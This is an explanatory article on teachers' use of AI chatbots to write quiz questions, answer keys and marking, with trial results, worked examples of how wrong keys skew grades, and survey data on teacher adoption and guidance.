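Answering questions from memory is one of the best-supported ways to study, and models make it much easier to get questions. *Enhancing Student Learning with LLM-Generated Retrieval Practice Questions* describes a trial with about 60 students in two university data science courses in spring 2025. In one week, the instructor paused every 10 to 15 minutes for five multiple-choice questions, mostly written by Gemini 2.0 Flash or 2.5 Flash. Students got immediate feedback and unlimited retries. A quiz the following week covered the same material. The instructor then taught another week without practice questions and gave a second quiz.

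Students averaged 89% on the first quiz and 73% on the second. If we pick one score at random from each quiz, the score from the first quiz will be higher about 84% of the time, counting ties as half.

The design can't show how much of the gap came from practice, because the two quizzes covered different topics and the second topic or quiz may have been harder. No group practised with human-written questions, so the trial also can't show whether the model's questions were as good.

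The students also never saw most of what the model wrote. The instructor usually had to ask for at least 15 questions to get five good ones, because about two thirds fell short. Some of these were only trivial or too easy, but others were misleading. One asked about `arr.rank`, supposedly an attribute that gives the number of axes in an array. The lectures had never mentioned it, and the real attribute in NumPy, the Python library the course used, is `ndim`. A student who tried to use the invented name would get an error.

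The paper also cites a study by Yusof in which students who used ChatGPT for practice scored better in the final exam than earlier classes that hadn't, though the classes may have differed in other ways. Broader claims that AI improves learning also need caution, because a review described in *The Research on AI in Education Is a Mess* (Sawchuk, 2026) found serious flaws in recent studies that pooled the evidence for them.

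An occasional wrong answer in the key is unlikely to outweigh the benefit of practice. If 2 answers in 100 are wrong, the student still gets correct feedback on the other 98 questions. Wrong answers do more harm to beginners and in subjects where later lessons build on earlier ones.

### An automatically marked quiz penalises students who are right

One of the rejected data science questions asked which cost function people use to train logistic regression, a common method for predicting categories. The options included log likelihood and cross-entropy. Maximising the first is the same as minimising the second, so a student could defend either answer. If the marking software accepts only one answer, students who choose the other lose a mark even if they understand the method.

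The effect on grades is usually small. Suppose a course has 120 quiz questions that together count for 20% of the grade, and three have wrong keys. A student who knows all three answers loses 3/120 of that 20%, or half a percentage point of the course grade.

A wrong score can do more damage when someone acts on it. A teacher who sees that most of the class got a question wrong may spend a lesson reteaching something the students already know. Software that chooses the next exercise from quiz results may send a student back to easier work.

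### Two wrong keys in a graded exam

Suppose a test has 40 four-option questions and a pass mark of 24, and the answer key is wrong on two questions. On each of those two, a student who gives the right answer loses a mark, and a student who picks the key's wrong answer gains one. Any other wrong answer correctly scores zero.

The table shows how often students near the pass mark would get the wrong result if the two miskeyed questions were a random pair and students' wrong answers were spread evenly over the three wrong options.

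| Score with correct keys | Deserved result | Chance of the opposite result |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | Fail | 2% |
| 23 | Fail | 10% |
| 24 | Pass | 68% |
| 25 | Pass | 38% |

Two wrong answers in the key can't move a score by more than two marks, so they can only change the result for students within two marks of the pass mark. In a year group of 200 with an average score of 28 and a standard deviation of 6, about 12 students who should have passed would fail, and about one who should have failed would pass.

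Most of the wrong results are unfair failures because students near the pass mark know about 60% of the answers, and only a third of their wrong answers match the incorrect key. The balance between unfair failures and unfair passes changes if the key reflects a popular misconception. If every wrong answer matched the key, about eight students would wrongly fail and three would wrongly pass.

The teacher might not notice either problem from the overall results. In the first case, the class average would be only about 1.2 marks too low, and a slightly harder test could produce the same drop. Rescoring can fix the results, but only after somebody finds the wrong keys.

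### Question banks can spread an error

Many teachers save questions for next year or share them with colleagues. If 30 teachers each give a class of 25 the same question with the wrong answer key, it reaches 750 students. Each teacher may assume that whoever shared the question checked the key.

A shared bank could also make the error easier to find. One class of 25 gives too few answers for reliable statistics, but 750 answers would often reveal the fault. This works only if the bank collects students' answers and someone looks at them. Otherwise, the same mistake returns every year. Correcting the question in the bank doesn't correct copies teachers have already downloaded.

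A wrong answer key in an old exam could also cause errors in new questions, because models sometimes receive past exams as source material, as in the American college trial. The new questions would be worded differently, so a search for copies of the original question might miss them. Such a chain of errors has not been documented, but the risk is a good reason to check old keys before giving them to a model.

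### When the same model writes, answers and marks

Teachers can also ask a model to take the test. In *How to find the problems in an assessment before pupils sit it*, Anderson (2026) shares Matthew Wemyss's suggestion to have Copilot, Microsoft's chatbot, sit an assessment as several invented pupils. The aim is to find unclear wording, assumed knowledge and problems with the mark scheme.

Trying the test on pupils invented by Copilot is an easy way to check the wording again. It is a weaker check on the answer key if Copilot also wrote the test, since the invented pupils may make the same mistakes.

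Some teachers also use AI for marking. In the Ipsos survey, 15% of teachers who had used AI for work (about 9% of all teachers) had used it to grade or give written feedback. In England, 46% of AI users had used it for marking, though Wespieser notes that this use was less in-depth.

The same chatbot might write the question about the blood vessel, help a student revise the night before and mark the answers. That student would get the mark for answering "pulmonary artery", as the chatbot taught, while a classmate who learned "pulmonary vein" from the textbook would not. Because the chatbot's question, key and marking all agree, the error would come to light only if the classmate complained or the teacher read the answers.

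### What teachers say for and against

The main argument for using AI is that it saves time. In Tes' *How I use AI to build better assessments* (2026), maths teacher Shabih Bashir argues that past papers and examiners' notes are invaluable for guiding students but take a long time to find, and that AI can help. Using AI to find an official question is safer than using it to write a new one, because the official question comes with a mark scheme that examiners have already used. The teacher still has to check that the AI has copied the question and mark scheme correctly.

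Teachers who use AI mostly report modest benefits. In the Ipsos survey, 69% said it made them more productive, but 43% saved less than an hour a week or no time at all. Only 16% said it had improved their teaching materials a lot, while 56% said a little. Gallup found that teachers who used AI at least weekly saved more time, an average of 5.9 hours a week.

These are teachers' own estimates and may not include the time for proper checking, which can take over an hour for a 20-item quiz. Teachers who used to write every question by hand could still save time, but those who used to take quizzes from a textbook might not.

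In *You Can Use AI to Create Assessments in a Snap. You Shouldn’t*, Cipriano, Huggins-Manley and Lu (2026) urge caution about using AI to build, score or interpret tests. In the Teacher Tapp survey, 56% of teachers who didn't use AI also worried about whether its information was reliable, while only 19% lacked confidence in learning to use it.

The objections to unchecked questions are strongest for tests that count toward a grade. On a practice quiz, a teacher can tell students that the key may be wrong and invite them to challenge it. A teacher who gave the same warning on a final exam would be admitting that they hadn't finished preparing it.

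### Who is responsible when a student appeals?

Schools often give teachers no formal guidance on using AI. *Most Teachers Receive No Formal Guidance on AI Use*, by Ash and Senseman, reports a Gallup survey of 2,069 American public-school teachers from February and March 2026. Only 18% had received any formal guidance on using AI for their work, 48% had received only informal guidance and 34% had received none. In New Zealand, the government's school review body, ERO, found in *Ready or not* that schools often rely on individual teachers to decide how and when to use AI.

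A student with a disputed mark therefore usually has to go to the teacher who set the test. The teacher may not know why the key gives that answer, because the chatbot wrote the key. Asking the chatbot again won't settle the dispute, since it may repeat the error.

Wrong answer keys in ordinary classes rarely leave a public record, because a teacher can correct the marks without telling anyone outside the class. One of the better-known university disputes over teachers' use of AI was about lecture notes. In 2025 the New York Times reported that a student at Northeastern University had found an instruction to ChatGPT left in a professor's notes. She complained and asked the university to refund her tuition for the course, more than $8,000, but it refused. The professor told the newspaper that he wished he had looked at the material more closely.

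A student is less likely to spot an error in the answer key, especially if the teacher returns only a score. Schools can make appeals possible by showing students the questions and key after the test, naming a person to decide disputes, and setting a deadline for objections.
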